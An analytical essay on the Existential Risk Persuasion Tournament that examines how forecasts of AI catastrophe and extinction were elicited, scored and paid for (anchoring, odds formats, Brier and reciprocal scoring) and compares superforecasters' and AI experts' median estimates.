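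For some quantities, participants gave five figures, ranging from their 5th percentile (the value they thought the true figure had a 5% chance of falling below) to their 95th. FRI entered some of these answers into researcher Ajeya Cotra's model of when developers could afford the computing power for AI that transforms the economy. The inputs included the price of computing, developers' willingness to spend and the efficiency of algorithms.

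Concepts like artificial general intelligence (AGI) were harder to define, so one XPT question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by a given date. This settled who would decide, but participants then had to forecast Bostrom's judgement and his willingness to announce it, as well as the technology. In the postmortem survey, FRI defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or a comparably profound transformation. Its definition of "transformative AI" required world output in one year to exceed 115% of the highest level in any earlier year.

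The forecasts depended heavily on these definitions. In the survey, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 and a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by the same date. In the tournament, superforecasters had given a 50% chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060. Fewer people answered the survey, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The postmortem survey also changed the extinction question. FRI asked participants to assume AGI by 2070 and then estimate the chance of "human extinction", without requiring that AI cause it or mentioning 5,000 survivors. Hadshar presents these answers alongside the AI extinction forecasts and notes that the definitions differed slightly. Leaving out the cause matters more than leaving out the survivor threshold, because forecasters could include extinction from a nuclear war that had nothing to do with AI.

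The tournament included short-range questions partly so that researchers could later check whether people who did well on them also did well on the distant ones. Karger and colleagues had called good early indicators of distant outcomes "elusive" before the tournament began, and FRI later used its conditional-tree method to look for better ones. It interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and turned their suggestions into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their forecast of AI extinction. By their estimates, the new questions resolving in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. The panel was small, and its members were predicting how their own views would change. FRI didn't compare the new questions with the XPT's, but the result suggests that interesting questions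 about AI are often of little use for forecasting extinction.

### Earlier estimates as anchors

Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number one has just seen, even when that number is a poor guide. The XPT's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier forecasts: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. A reader of the working paper noticed that four of the seven were 5% and doubted that the experts' median was close to that figure by coincidence.

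The earlier figures didn't all measure the same thing. One well-known estimate comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who broke the danger from AI by 2070 into steps. He gave 65% that people will be able to build AI systems capable enough to be dangerous, 80% that they will have strong incentives to do so, 40% that safe versions will be much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones, and 65% that some unsafe systems will seek power and do great damage. Multiplying these gives

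0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.135

or about 14%. Hadshar's comparison table puts this figure alongside the XPT's forecasts of AI catastrophe, although Carlsmith's example of great damage was more than a trillion dollars, which is a long way from 800 million deaths. Carlsmith's estimate for existential catastrophe was 5%. One participant suspected that long chains like this drift towards about 5% whatever the subject, because people who can't picture a step clearly give it a middling probability. Six steps at 60% each, for example, come to 4.7%.

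This participant also recalled that roughly an eighth of their group had copied Carlsmith's structure and put in their own numbers. Another participant, who had put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, thought many people had treated Ord's 10% as the pessimists' position and hadn't wanted to sound crazier than that. If so, the list lowered some estimates as well as raising others.

The medians are weak evidence of anchoring. The AI experts' final median of 3% is close to 5%, the most common figure on the list, and their first-stage median of 6% was closer. But the superforecasters had the same list, and their final median was 0.38%. The reader who raised the problem replied that superforecasters are better at resisting anchors and would have noticed that most of the estimates came from people linked to effective altruism. That may be true, but an anchoring theory is hard to test if it also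 explains why people ignored the anchor.

Many of the experts came from the same circles as the people who had made the earlier estimates, so a simpler explanation is that they would have answered 5% even without seeing the list. FRI could distinguish between the two explanations by showing the list to a random half of the participants in a future tournament.

### Percentages, odds and the public survey

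FRI's survey of the public gives stronger evidence that presentation matters. In it, 912 people answered some of the XPT's questions. Bridget Williams, who wrote up another part of the results with FRI, describes them as college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. They first answered in percentages, and their medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Karger's first thought was that the organisers could have skipped the tournament and "just asked random people on the internet".

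FRI then surveyed the same sample again using a different method. It first showed respondents ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as 1 in X, after the examples | How many times lower |
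|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The lower figures are not reliable evidence of the public's real opinion. When FRI removed the rarest examples in a further round, several respondents picked the lowest remaining number. Karger thought they might have no feel for such numbers, or might only be saying that the risk was very low. A percentage can be just as misleading. Karger cites Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said on a *New York Times* podcast that she was an optimist about the risk of AI wiping out humanity, and then put the chance at about 15%.

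Readers of the results disagreed about whether the odds format or the rare examples did more to lower the answers. One argued that the format alone would lower them, because people see odds mostly in connection with lotteries and other long shots, and percentages mostly for events that could easily go either way. Another thought the rare examples mattered more and offered a small bet on it. This second reader proposed a test in which one group would see the rare events as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003%, and another would see odds with only ordinary examples, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

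Nobody knows how much the new method would have changed the answers of the tournament's own participants. The FRI employee expected a weaker effect among experts and superforecasters than among the public. A reader replied that a weaker effect could still be large, since the public's answer fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. In the reader's hypothetical example, the method would lower the superforecasters' median by three orders of magnitude, to about 1 in 263,000, and the experts' by four, to about 1 in 333,000, which would nearly eliminate the gap between them. The reader had no evidence for those particular numbers. But both groups did answer in percentages, and if one group is more sensitive to the format than the other, the format could account for part of the gap.

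At the time of Karger's interview, published in September 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) hadn't tried the odds version on experts or superforecasters. It had begun an experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on events whose true frequency is known, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers. When FRI published its analysis of the first resolved questions, it still listed better methods for low-probability forecasts as forthcoming work.

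Karger tried a version of the idea on Rodriguez during the interview. She first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, and the right answer was about 1 in 50,000. The example made her estimate higher and more accurate, so examples don't always push people towards tiny numbers. But there are no statistics on AI extinction, as there are on deaths from stings and lightning. Karger hopes to work up to such questions gradually, for instance by asking how likely a random person will be to die from lightning in 50 years, when the old statistics may no longer be a good guide.

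## Scoring and paying for forecasts that cannot be checked for decades

The XPT's organisers could promise a bonus for accurate forecasts about 2024, but few people would work harder for a bonus paid in 2100. They therefore based pay on engagement as well as accuracy, offering each participant between $2,000 and $10,000 when they recruited in spring 2022. They also promised $2,000 prizes to ten of the people who completed the application survey, and applicants could raise their chance of winning by answering some of its forecasting questions accurately.

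Someone who did the advertised minimum of 36 to 48 hours and earned $2,000 would have made about $42 to $56 an hour, and someone who read every comment thread would have made much less. The offer gave a single pay range instead of separate sums for taking part, forecasting well and persuading people, so participants couldn't tell from it which of these paid best.

In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that the organisers put grant money in escrow to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for accurate short-range forecasts. He said it is very hard to make people care whether they will get $10 for being right about 2100, so for those questions the organisers paid people for predicting what other participants would say. The Forecasting Research Institute also describes a bonus for participants who wrote persuasive rationales and predicted other people's forecasts well.

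| What a participant produced | What the organisers judged it by | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts on short-range questions | Real outcomes | Accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030 |
| Own forecasts of long-run existential risk | Nothing | None for accuracy |
| Predictions of what superforecasters and experts would say | Those groups' forecasts | Bonus for being close |
| Written rationales | Persuasiveness, plus the writer's skill at predicting others | Bonus for doing well at both |

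### How a squared-error score rewards honesty

The short-range bonuses used a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The standard example is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

Brier score = (q − y)²

where q is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1.

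Aldous (2019) gives a short calculation that explains why honesty pays. If the event has probability p and the forecaster reports q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), which depends only on the event. The other term is zero when q equals p and grows as q moves away from p in either direction. Forecasters don't know the true probability, but they can use their own belief instead. Someone who believes the probability is 30% expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 30%, and 0.25 from reporting either 10% or 50%.

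This argument assumes that payment rises and falls with the score. *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, a forum post, points out that trying to finish among the top few differs from trying to be accurate, especially when there are few questions. Suppose ten people all believe an event has a 60% chance, and only the best score wins a prize. If nine of them report 60%, the tenth can report 100% and win outright whenever the event happens, which raises their chance of winning from one in ten to 60%. If they all believed that a catastrophe had a 1% chance, the best way to win would be to report 0%.

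Forecasters may also shade their answers when they stand to gain or lose from the event itself. Armantier and Treich (2010) studied this problem through theory and experiment in *Eliciting Beliefs*. Extinction is an extreme case, because nobody collects a bonus afterwards. A forecaster who thinks only about the money can therefore consider just the score if extinction doesn't happen, which is q². The best report is then 0%, whatever the forecaster believes.

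Even a perfectly honest forecaster gains almost nothing from accuracy when the probabilities are this small. The XPT's median forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 were 0.01% for superforecasters and 0.35% for AI experts. The Brier scores for those two forecasts would be:

| Outcome by 2030 | Score for 0.01% | Score for 0.35% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI catastrophe | 0.00000001 | 0.00001225 | about 0.00001 |
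| AI catastrophe | 0.9998 | 0.9930 | about 0.007 |

Both groups thought a catastrophe by 2030 very unlikely. If none occurs, the superforecasters will have the better Brier score, but only by about 0.00001. If the organisers had offered $1,000 minus $1,000 times the Brier score, the groups' payments would differ by about one cent. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, penalises confident mistakes far more heavily, but the groups' scores would still be nearly the same if no catastrophe occurred.

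If no AI catastrophe happens by 2030, that will also be very weak evidence about which group was right. An event with a 0.35% chance fails to happen more than 99 times in 100. About 850 independent questions of this kind would all have to resolve without a catastrophe before 0.35% looked clearly too high, because the chance of that happening if 0.35% were correct is about 5%. The XPT has one such question about AI for 2030.

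The short-range bonuses therefore reward people mainly for what they know about subjects other than the risk of human extinction from AI. The 38 questions that the Forecasting Research Institute has been able to score are about bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress. Answering them well shows skill, but it doesn't directly test anyone's estimate of the extinction risk.

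### Predicting what other people will forecast

For long-run risks, the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave three answers to a question such as the chance of AI extinction by 2100:

1. Their own forecast.
2. A prediction of the superforecasters' median.
3. A prediction of the median among experts on that risk.

Once the forecasts were in, the organisers could compare answers 2 and 3 with the groups' medians. In their 2022 plan for the tournament, Karger and colleagues called this "shadowing", because every question that would take decades to resolve had a companion question that they could score almost at once.

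Suppose, using invented numbers, that the superforecasters' median is 1% and the experts' is 5%. Ana believes the risk is 2%, and predicts medians of 0.8% and 4%. Ben believes it is 0.1%, and predicts 0.1% and 12%. If the organisers add up the squared errors in percentage points, Ana's total is 0.04 + 1 = 1.04 and Ben's is 0.81 + 49 = 49.81, so Ana wins. The calculation doesn't use her own forecast of 2%, so changing it to 50% would not reduce her payment.

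Squared errors can give odd results with small probabilities. Ben's prediction for the superforecasters was off by a factor of ten, but this added only 0.81 to his total. Predicting 6% for the experts when the answer was 5% would have added 1. A score based on ratios would penalize the tenfold error much more than the one-point error.

The case for the method is that the best way to predict careful forecasters is to work out the answer carefully oneself. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains this with an example in which Anna, Bob and Charlie must each say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number, and the prize is the same however much work they do. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Each of these is an equilibrium,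 meaning that nobody can do better by changing their answer alone.

Now suppose Anna always works hard, and Bob and Charlie know it. If they also expect a careful search to lead everyone to the same answer, they do best by working hard too. Organisers try to create this situation by asking people to predict the answers of a panel with a good forecasting record. Karger's example of a bad panel is a random person in New York. Participants asked to predict that person's answer to a complicated question might say 50%, because they would expect a stranger to say that.

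Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical version. A forecaster cares about being close to the truth, with weight α, and about being close to the other forecasters' average, with weight π, which grows with the prize. With both errors squared, the best report is

(α × best guess of the truth + π × best guess of others' average) ÷ (α + π)

If everyone has independent and unbiased evidence, each person's best guess of the average forecast is also their best guess of the truth, so they report what they believe. But someone who believes the risk is 2% might expect the others to say 5% and care three times as much about winning the prize as about reporting the truth. They would then report (2 + 15) ÷ 4 = 4.25%, and a reader who sees only that number can't tell that they believe 2%. The XPT avoided this problem by asking for people's own forecasts separately.

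### Were the long-run forecasts "incentivised"?

The abstract of *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) describes the tournament as "incentivizing thoughtful forecasts, explanations, persuasion, and updating". When readers wondered why Samotsvety's estimates of AI risk were so much higher than the XPT's, someone replied that one reason to favour the XPT's superforecasters was that they had incentives through reciprocal scoring.

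On long-run existential risk, participants were paid for predicting the two groups' forecasts, not for the accuracy of their own, which Karger called "unincentivised" in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published. The published results focus mainly on these unpaid forecasts, including the medians of 0.38% and 3% for AI extinction. It is less clear how the organisers treated the 2030 risk forecasts, which were both short-range and about existential risk, but any accuracy bonus on them would have been tiny for the reasons above.

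Because these forecasts were unpaid, participants had no financial reason to move their own answer towards the majority view, which they could enter in a separate box. Karger's team could also compare its results with work from before the XPT, in which researchers had simply asked experts for their estimates of existential risk. The drawback is that participants had no direct financial reason to think harder about their own answer.

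The other payments may still have helped indirectly, because someone who has to predict what both superforecasters and experts will say may read more arguments and revise their own view. Participants also had reputations among their teammates, and many cared about the subject. But this is not the same as paying people for accurate extinction forecasts, so the XPT's headline numbers are best treated as the considered opinions of people in a paid tournament.

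### Testing the method against real outcomes

Karger and colleagues compared reciprocal scoring with ordinary scoring in June 2021. They recruited 1,479 people through Prolific and asked them to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, a little over three weeks later. The questions covered COVID-19 cases, deaths and vaccinations, the price of oil, the S&P 500, temperatures in New York and Sydney, and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each quantity, people gave five percentiles of their forecast, from the 5th to the 95th.

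The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups, and 1,284 remained after they excluded people who rushed, failed attention checks or gave impossible answers. They told one group that the five people whose forecasts were closest to the real outcomes, as measured by a Brier score, would win $100 each. They told another group that the prizes would go to the people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. They told the control group that nobody would score their answers and that a lottery would decide the prizes. Another 17 participants, all superforecasters, answered the same questions under the ordinary scoring rule.

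The researchers scored each person by their squared errors, on a scale where the control group's average was 0 and lower scores are better. The control group's median is below 0 because a few very bad forecasts raised its average.

| Group | People | Median score, middle estimate only | Median score, all five estimates | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, no scoring | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
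| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On participants' median estimates, the reciprocal group did about as well as the group scored against real outcomes (p = 0.40 for the difference), and both clearly beat the control group. This is good evidence for the method, because the researchers assigned participants to groups at random and preregistered their analysis. But when the ten questions were analyzed individually, only two or three showed a detectable advantage of reciprocal scoring over no scoring.

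When the researchers counted all five estimates, the people scored against outcomes did somewhat better than the reciprocal group (p = 0.03). The extra estimates include the unlikely high and low values, so reciprocal scoring may be weaker in the part of the forecast that matters most for rare disasters. However, the difference was small and might not appear in another experiment.

XPT participants were not paid for the accuracy of their own extinction forecasts. The experiment's control group was not paid for accuracy either, and it was the least accurate of the three groups. The comparison is unfair to the XPT, since its participants spent months on the subject and the control group spent about 37 minutes on ten questions. But the experiment supports the paid predictions of other people's views more directly than it supports participants' own extinction forecasts.

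### The COVID-19 policy forecasts

The same researchers had already tried reciprocal scoring on questions that nobody can ever resolve. In the summer of 2020, they recruited two teams of 12 people with strong forecasting records, and 22 of the 24 were in the final sample. The forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020, and then how many would die if the US immediately adopted each of 13 policies. Eleven were single measures, such as a federal mask mandate or closing schools, and two were bundles. The difference between the baseline forecast and a policy forecast is the estimated number of lives the policy would save.

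Nobody can check an estimate of what other policies would have done, because the country adopted only one set. So the researchers paid each person according to how close their estimates were to the other team's median. The forecasters worked alone for four days, then discussed the questions within their own team for the rest of the two weeks. The teams had no contact with each other.

They agreed closely about which policies would work best. The rank correlation between their estimates of lives saved in 2020 was 0.83, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The combined ranking of both bundles and all the single policies was plausible. A mask mandate combined with free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order ranked first, with an estimated 48,000 lives saved, and a $20 billion prize for a vaccine ranked last, with an estimate of zero.

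Later research supports parts of this ranking. A study of 114 areas in Europe also found that limits on large gatherings were among the less effective measures. But the forecasters thought a stay-at-home order would save more lives than any other single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues reply that the order in their question was much stricter than many of the recommendations and requirements the US adopted.

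The baseline forecasts did much worse. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, and the actual figure was just under 379,000, about a third higher. For 2021 the median was 110,212, but 317,000 people had died by 29 September. That was already above the median of the forecasters' 95th percentiles for the whole year, which was 300,000. New variants would have been hard to foresee in August 2020. Still, two teams can agree on how to rank policies while their members greatly underestimate the death toll.

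The study also had no comparison group of equally skilled people under a different rule. Both teams could read the same epidemiological models and news reports, so they might have agreed just as closely without the payments.

### Why the results don't settle forecasts for 2100

A forecaster who perfectly predicts a panel's answers will still be wrong if the panel is wrong. In the June 2021 experiment, the superforecasters were more accurate than everyone else, so participants who tried to predict the panel's answers were aiming at good ones. Nobody knows whether the XPT's superforecasters are close to the truth about 2100. The experts, whose median was the other target, had been chosen for their knowledge of a subject, not their forecasting record.

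The experiment's questions were also very different from questions about AI extinction. A forecaster can look up this week's oil price or last June's temperatures in New York, and three weeks leave little time for the world to change, but there are no past AI extinctions to consult. The experiment also asked for quantities, such as a number of cases or a price, so it didn't test whether reciprocal scoring helps people choose between probabilities of 0.38% and 3%.

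The XPT's participants were also less independent than the two COVID-19 teams. Superforecasters and experts debated in merged teams and later read other teams' pages, so by the end a participant could predict the other group's forecasts partly by remembering what its members had written. Remembering this makes the prediction easier but doesn't make anyone's view of AI more accurate.

In their 2022 plan, Karger and colleagues wrote that scores for predicting other people's forecasts are highly correlated with scores for predicting events, "at least in the short run". But they would trust scores for predicting forecasts only if these could be shown to reduce random variation or bias in people's estimates, or to predict real events. For questions about 2100, researchers can already check whether estimates vary less, but they can't measure bias without knowing the answer.

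### Agreeing on the wrong answer

People could converge on a shared error. In the mathematical model above, everyone's evidence is unbiased, so individual mistakes tend to cancel out. But if everyone has read the same misleading reports, and these push every estimate up by the same amount, each person will expect the others to give the same inflated answer. A larger prize would then make them study the reports more carefully and agree more closely on that wrong answer.

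Defenders of reciprocal scoring can reply that the choice of panel matters, and that people with good records should be less likely to share a crude mistake. The XPT also had two panels that disagreed, and participants had to predict both, so the payments didn't push everyone towards a single consensus. But when the experts say 3% and the superforecasters 0.38%, reciprocal scoring can identify who understands both groups without giving any reason to think that either group is right.

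### Knowing one's peers

People may also do well because they know the other participants. Even without knowing much about AI, someone with years in the effective altruism movement could have a good idea of what many XPT experts would say about it, and a veteran of forecasting tournaments could have a good idea of what superforecasters would say.

In an anonymous survey of the elite COVID-19 forecasters, 12 of the 19 who completed it said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and seven said they had sometimes reported something else. Those seven put the average difference at 15%. Asked about their reasons, seven people said they had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Five thought they had spotted patterns in how forecasters would respond, and four thought the other team might be biased.

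Karger and colleagues argue that a skilled panel makes such adjustments less profitable, because it is hard to outguess good forecasters by assuming they are biased. They also consider people who might leave out private information because they expect the panel not to know it. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. This reasoning works for an obscure newspaper article but not for an unpublished result inside an AI company, which outsiders have almost no chance of finding. One discovery is also not enough to change a median, because the person who makes it still has to convince the rest of the team.

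The scoring formula could also add bias. Many people assume that others think roughly as they do. With the invented medians of 1% and 5%, someone who believes 20% and predicts 20% for both groups gets a total squared error of 586. Someone who believes 0.1% and predicts 0.1% for both gets about 25. Both assumed that others share their view, but the first person's error is more than 20 times as large. If the organisers measured errors this way, the link the XPT found between low risk estimates and good reciprocal scores could come partly from the arithmetic.

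Karger's answer to the broader complaint was that understanding other groups is valuable in itself. That seems right for a tournament about disagreement, since a person who can accurately say what the other side believes has probably listened to it. But this is a different skill from forecasting extinction. The 2021 experiment tested whether people became more accurate when they tried to predict a good panel's forecasts, not whether those who matched the panel most often were the best forecasters of distant events.

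Cheating and laziness are easier to deal with. Friends on different teams could agree on their answers in advance, so Karger and colleagues suggest hiding who is on each team, using more than two teams and watching how people reason. To discourage laziness, they recommend that everyone contribute regularly and visibly to the discussion. One XPT participant recalled that the organisers required this in the first team stage, but not after superforecasters and experts began arguing with each other.

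### Paying people to persuade

People who are paid to change others' minds have a reason to leave out doubts and facts that weaken their case. The persuasion score in the organisers' 2022 plan would penalise misleading arguments, but it can't be calculated until the outcome is known, which will be too late for the questions about 2100.

This is why the XPT's persuasion bonus also required people to predict others' forecasts well. The condition excludes forceful advocates who don't know what others think, but it is less effective against skilled ones, because knowing what people believe helps in choosing arguments that will persuade them. Persuasion can also improve the persuader's own reciprocal score. If an expert convinces five superforecasters from the lower half of the group to raise their forecasts well above the median, the median moves up to the forecast that was five places higher,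 and the expert is well placed to predict the change.

With 89 superforecasters, one person could rarely shift the median far, and few participants changed their minds. A better check would be whether people who were persuaded by arguments on short-range questions moved closer to the actual outcomes, but the organisers have too few early forecasts on those questions to tell.

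## The estimates of AI catastrophe and extinction for 2030, 2050 and 2100

The table gives the tournament's final median forecasts, as Hadshar reports them, for AI catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dead within five years) and AI extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left).

| Outcome | Group | People | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
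| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The count of 29 experts on extinction is two higher than McCluskey's.

Each figure covers the whole period up to its date, so the chance of extinction by 2100 includes the chance of extinction by 2050. Subtracting the 2050 figure from the 2100 figure gives a rough idea of when each group expected the danger. For the superforecasters, 0.35 of the 0.38 percentage points fall after 2050, more than nine-tenths of the total. For the AI experts, 1.9 of the 3 points fall after 2050, a little under two-thirds.

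The superforecasters' estimates imply that the annual risk of extinction rises from about 0.0015% between 2030 and 2050 to 0.007% between 2050 and 2100. The experts' estimates imply a fall from 0.054% to 0.038%. This fits when each group expected advanced AI. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts expected it by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060. The annual figures are rough because they come from subtracting one median from another, and the median forecaster for 2050 may not be the median forecaster for 2100.

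### Ratios and percentage points

Whether the two groups come closer together or move further apart at later dates depends on how one measures the gap.

| Date | Extinction: experts ÷ superforecasters | Extinction: gap in points | Catastrophe: experts ÷ superforecasters | Catastrophe: gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 200 | 0.02 | 35 | 0.34 |
| 2050 | 37 | 1.07 | 7 | 4.27 |
| 2100 | 8 | 2.62 | 6 | 9.87 |

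The 2030 ratio of 200, which compares 1 in 5,000 with 1 in a million, is the least reliable number in the table because it depends on whether people can tell tiny probabilities apart. If the median superforecaster had answered 0.001% instead of 0.0001%, the ratio would have been 20, and few people would have changed their plans for the decade. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that people may not forecast well when trying to distinguish one in a trillion from one in a billion, one in a million or 1%.

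Karger left readers to choose between ratios and percentage points, because the choice depends on what the forecast is for. Ratios matter when someone multiplies a probability by the size of a loss. Suppose a policy would halve the chance of AI extinction by 2100. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 120 million lives on average if the experts are right, and about 15 million if the superforecasters are. A disagreement between estimates of 50% and 60% is much wider in percentage points, but it would change the result by only a fifth.

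The difference in percentage points matters when someone has set a limit on acceptable risk. A government that wanted to keep the risk of AI catastrophe this century under 5% would have to act if it accepted the experts' estimate of 12%, but not if it accepted the superforecasters' 2%. Both groups' estimates for extinction are below 5%.

In the same interview, Rodriguez said that Clancy's results on whether scientific progress is worth its dangers differed greatly depending on which group's forecasts he used. Karger advised trying both. If a conclusion holds with both 0.3% and 3%, it doesn't matter which group one trusts, but if it holds with only one of them, one should be unsure of it.

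### How much of the gap is about catastrophe

In practice, AI could not wipe out humanity by 2100 without killing more than 10% of people in some five-year period along the way. One person's chance of AI extinction is therefore the product of two other probabilities:

p(extinction) = p(catastrophe) × p(extinction given catastrophe)

Dividing the extinction median by the catastrophe median gives a rough value for the last term.

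| Date | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 6% |
| 2050 | 4% | 22% |
| 2100 | 18% | 25% |

For 2100, the experts' estimate of catastrophe is 5.6 times the superforecasters', and their estimate of the chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction is 1.4 times as high. Multiplied together, these give the eightfold gap in the extinction estimates. Most of the disagreement about 2100 is therefore over whether AI will kill hundreds of millions of people, rather than whether anyone would survive such a disaster. For 2050, the two differences contribute almost equally to the gap, with a factor of about seven for catastrophe and five for the chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction.

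These percentages are ratios of medians, and they can badly misrepresent the individual forecasters. If three forecasters give 1%, 2% and 30% for catastrophe and, in the same order, 0.9%, 0.01% and 0.1% for extinction, the medians are 2% and 0.1%, which suggests that 5% of catastrophes end in extinction. But the forecasters' own ratios are 90%, 0.5% and 0.3%, with a median of 0.5%. The sound method is to calculate each person's ratio first. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2026 when it asked what share of all catastrophic risk comes from AI, and the same calculation is possible with the tournament's public data.

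### Medians, means and the spread inside each group

FRI's write-ups focus on medians, but a single high answer can raise the mean far above the median. In the first stage, one superforecaster put the chance of AI extinction by 2030 at 21.9%. With 88 forecasts, that answer would make the mean about 0.25% even if everyone else had answered zero. The group's final median was 0.0001%, about 2,500 times lower. FRI's charts cut off the top few per cent of answers, so this forecast is missing from some of them.

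The median also has the drawback of not reflecting how high the highest estimates are. Someone who thought each forecaster was equally likely to have the right probability should use the mean, because a one-in-88 chance that the true risk is 21.9% is a reason for concern. The usual objection to the mean is that a few high answers can determine it, and those answers may be careless or eccentric.

A third option is the geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude. It gives very low forecasts as much pull as very high ones, and it can't handle zeros, since one zero makes the whole average zero. The three methods give quite different answers. Turning every participant's forecast of AI extinction by 2100 into a constant yearly risk, and leaving out the zeros, produces these averages for superforecasters and experts together:

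| Method | Yearly risk of AI extinction |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.0055% |
| Median | 0.013% |
| Mean | 0.12% |

The mean is 22 times the geometric mean, so the choice of average changes the estimate by more than the eightfold difference between the superforecasters and the AI experts.

The forecasts vary so much that no average describes them well. Among the superforecasters, the highest estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was roughly 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Six superforecasters answered exactly zero. Taken literally, a zero means that no evidence could change the forecaster's mind, but some of the six may have rounded down. The median would be the same if all six had answered one in a billion.

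Two of the AI experts gave estimates far below the rest. The others were spread fairly evenly from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty, so few were close to the 3% figure. Their forecasts for 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude. The 15 general existential risk specialists agreed with each other more. Most of their forecasts for 2100 were within one or two orders of magnitude of each other, but their forecasts for 2030 were also far apart.

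People disagree more about the near future than about the distant one, and the reason may be partly arithmetic. By 2100, the worried forecasters' estimates are approaching 100% and can't go much higher, while someone who thinks extinction by 2030 is nearly impossible can always give an estimate ten, a hundred or a thousand times smaller.

Readers can easily miss this spread because the confidence intervals around the medians are narrow. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one reader noted that the upper ends of the 95% intervals for total extinction risk by 2100 were only two to five times the lower ends. Another commenter explained that the intervals cover uncertainty about each group's median forecast and leave out each forecaster's own uncertainty.

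The reason lies in how such an interval works. With n forecasts in order, a standard 95% interval for the median runs between these two positions:

n/2 − 0.98√n and n/2 + 0.98√n

With 88 superforecasters, the confidence interval for the median runs from about the 35th-lowest forecast to the 54th. The 34 forecasts below that range and the 34 above it could be far more extreme without changing the interval. People also tend to pick round numbers, so the interval can shrink to a single value if all 20 forecasters in the middle answer 1%. With 29 AI experts, the interval covers a larger share of the group, from about the 9th forecast to the 21st. For both groups, it shows only how much the median might have changed with a different random draw of similar people. The XPT's experts were volunteers, and the interval doesn't account for how other experts might differ from them.

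According to Hadshar, 78 of the 88 superforecasters answered the postmortem survey, and their median tournament estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, compared with 0.38% for all 88. Removing ten people can shift a median by at most five places, yet that was enough to cut the estimate by about 40%, so the second decimal place in 0.38% carries very little information. Among the experts who answered, the median was 2%, compared with 3% for all experts.

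The true risk may also lie outside the range between the two medians. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that three superforecasters had turned down his invitation because they thought the experts were wrong and the risks weren't real. Those who joined may therefore have been more worried than superforecasters in general. Some of the most worried experts may also have stayed away, because they wanted to spend the time reducing the risks. Karger was less concerned about this second effect because his experts' estimates resembled those in earlier work. But if people are bad at expressing very small probabilities, both groups' estimates could be much too high.

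### AI beside the other dangers

The superforecasters also forecast several other dangers on the same scale, and Hadshar lists the medians side by side. The figures for pathogens come from the postmortem survey, which covered only 2100.

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Extinction by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
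| Nuclear weapons | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | – | – | 0.8% | – | – | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | – | – | 1% | – | – | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |

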